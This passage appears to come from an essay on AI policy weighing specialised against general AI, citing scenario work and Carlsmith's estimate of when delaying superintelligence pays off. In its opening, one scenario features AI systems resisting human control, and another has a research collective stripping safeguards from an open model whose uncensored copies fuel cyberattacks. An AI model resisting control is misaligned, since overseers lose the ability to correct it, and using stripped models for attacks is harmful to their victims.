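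In the faster scenarios, AI brings major scientific advances and much stronger economic growth, but the fastest scenario also includes AI systems that resist human control. These outcomes are assumptions about how future developments might combine, so they are not a sound basis for calculating what would be lost under a cap.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, includes one, Plateau, that is closer to a world of specialised AI. General systems run into technical limits, and companies turn to smaller models for particular jobs and languages. In one ending, AI becomes cheap, useful and fairly safe. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of cyberattacks. This second ending starts with a breakthrough in general agents, so it is more a warning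 about how a plateau might end than about specialised tools.

The strongest argument against relying on specialised AI is that some problems cross many fields or have not been clearly defined. A specialised model can suggest a new drug, but a general one might also notice a flaw in the trial, find a cheaper way to manufacture the drug and explain it to regulators. Carlsmith expects the trade-offs to be harsher than supporters of tool AI hope. He sees a focus on tools as a temporary stage on the way to safe superintelligence, and thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

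He also estimates how much safer a delay would have to make AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly risk that a disaster unrelated to AI destroys humanity's future at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence could remove both risks, a further year of delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The threshold is closer to 1 point for someone who mainly counts people alive today, and closer to 0.1 for someone concerned with humanity's long-term survival.

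Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for a few years, but perhaps not for decades. His calculation assumes that superintelligence could prevent almost all deaths, which is highly speculative. A longer delay would be easier to justify if the benefits were smaller. If general AI mainly made office work faster, for example, people could wait a long time for it without losing much.
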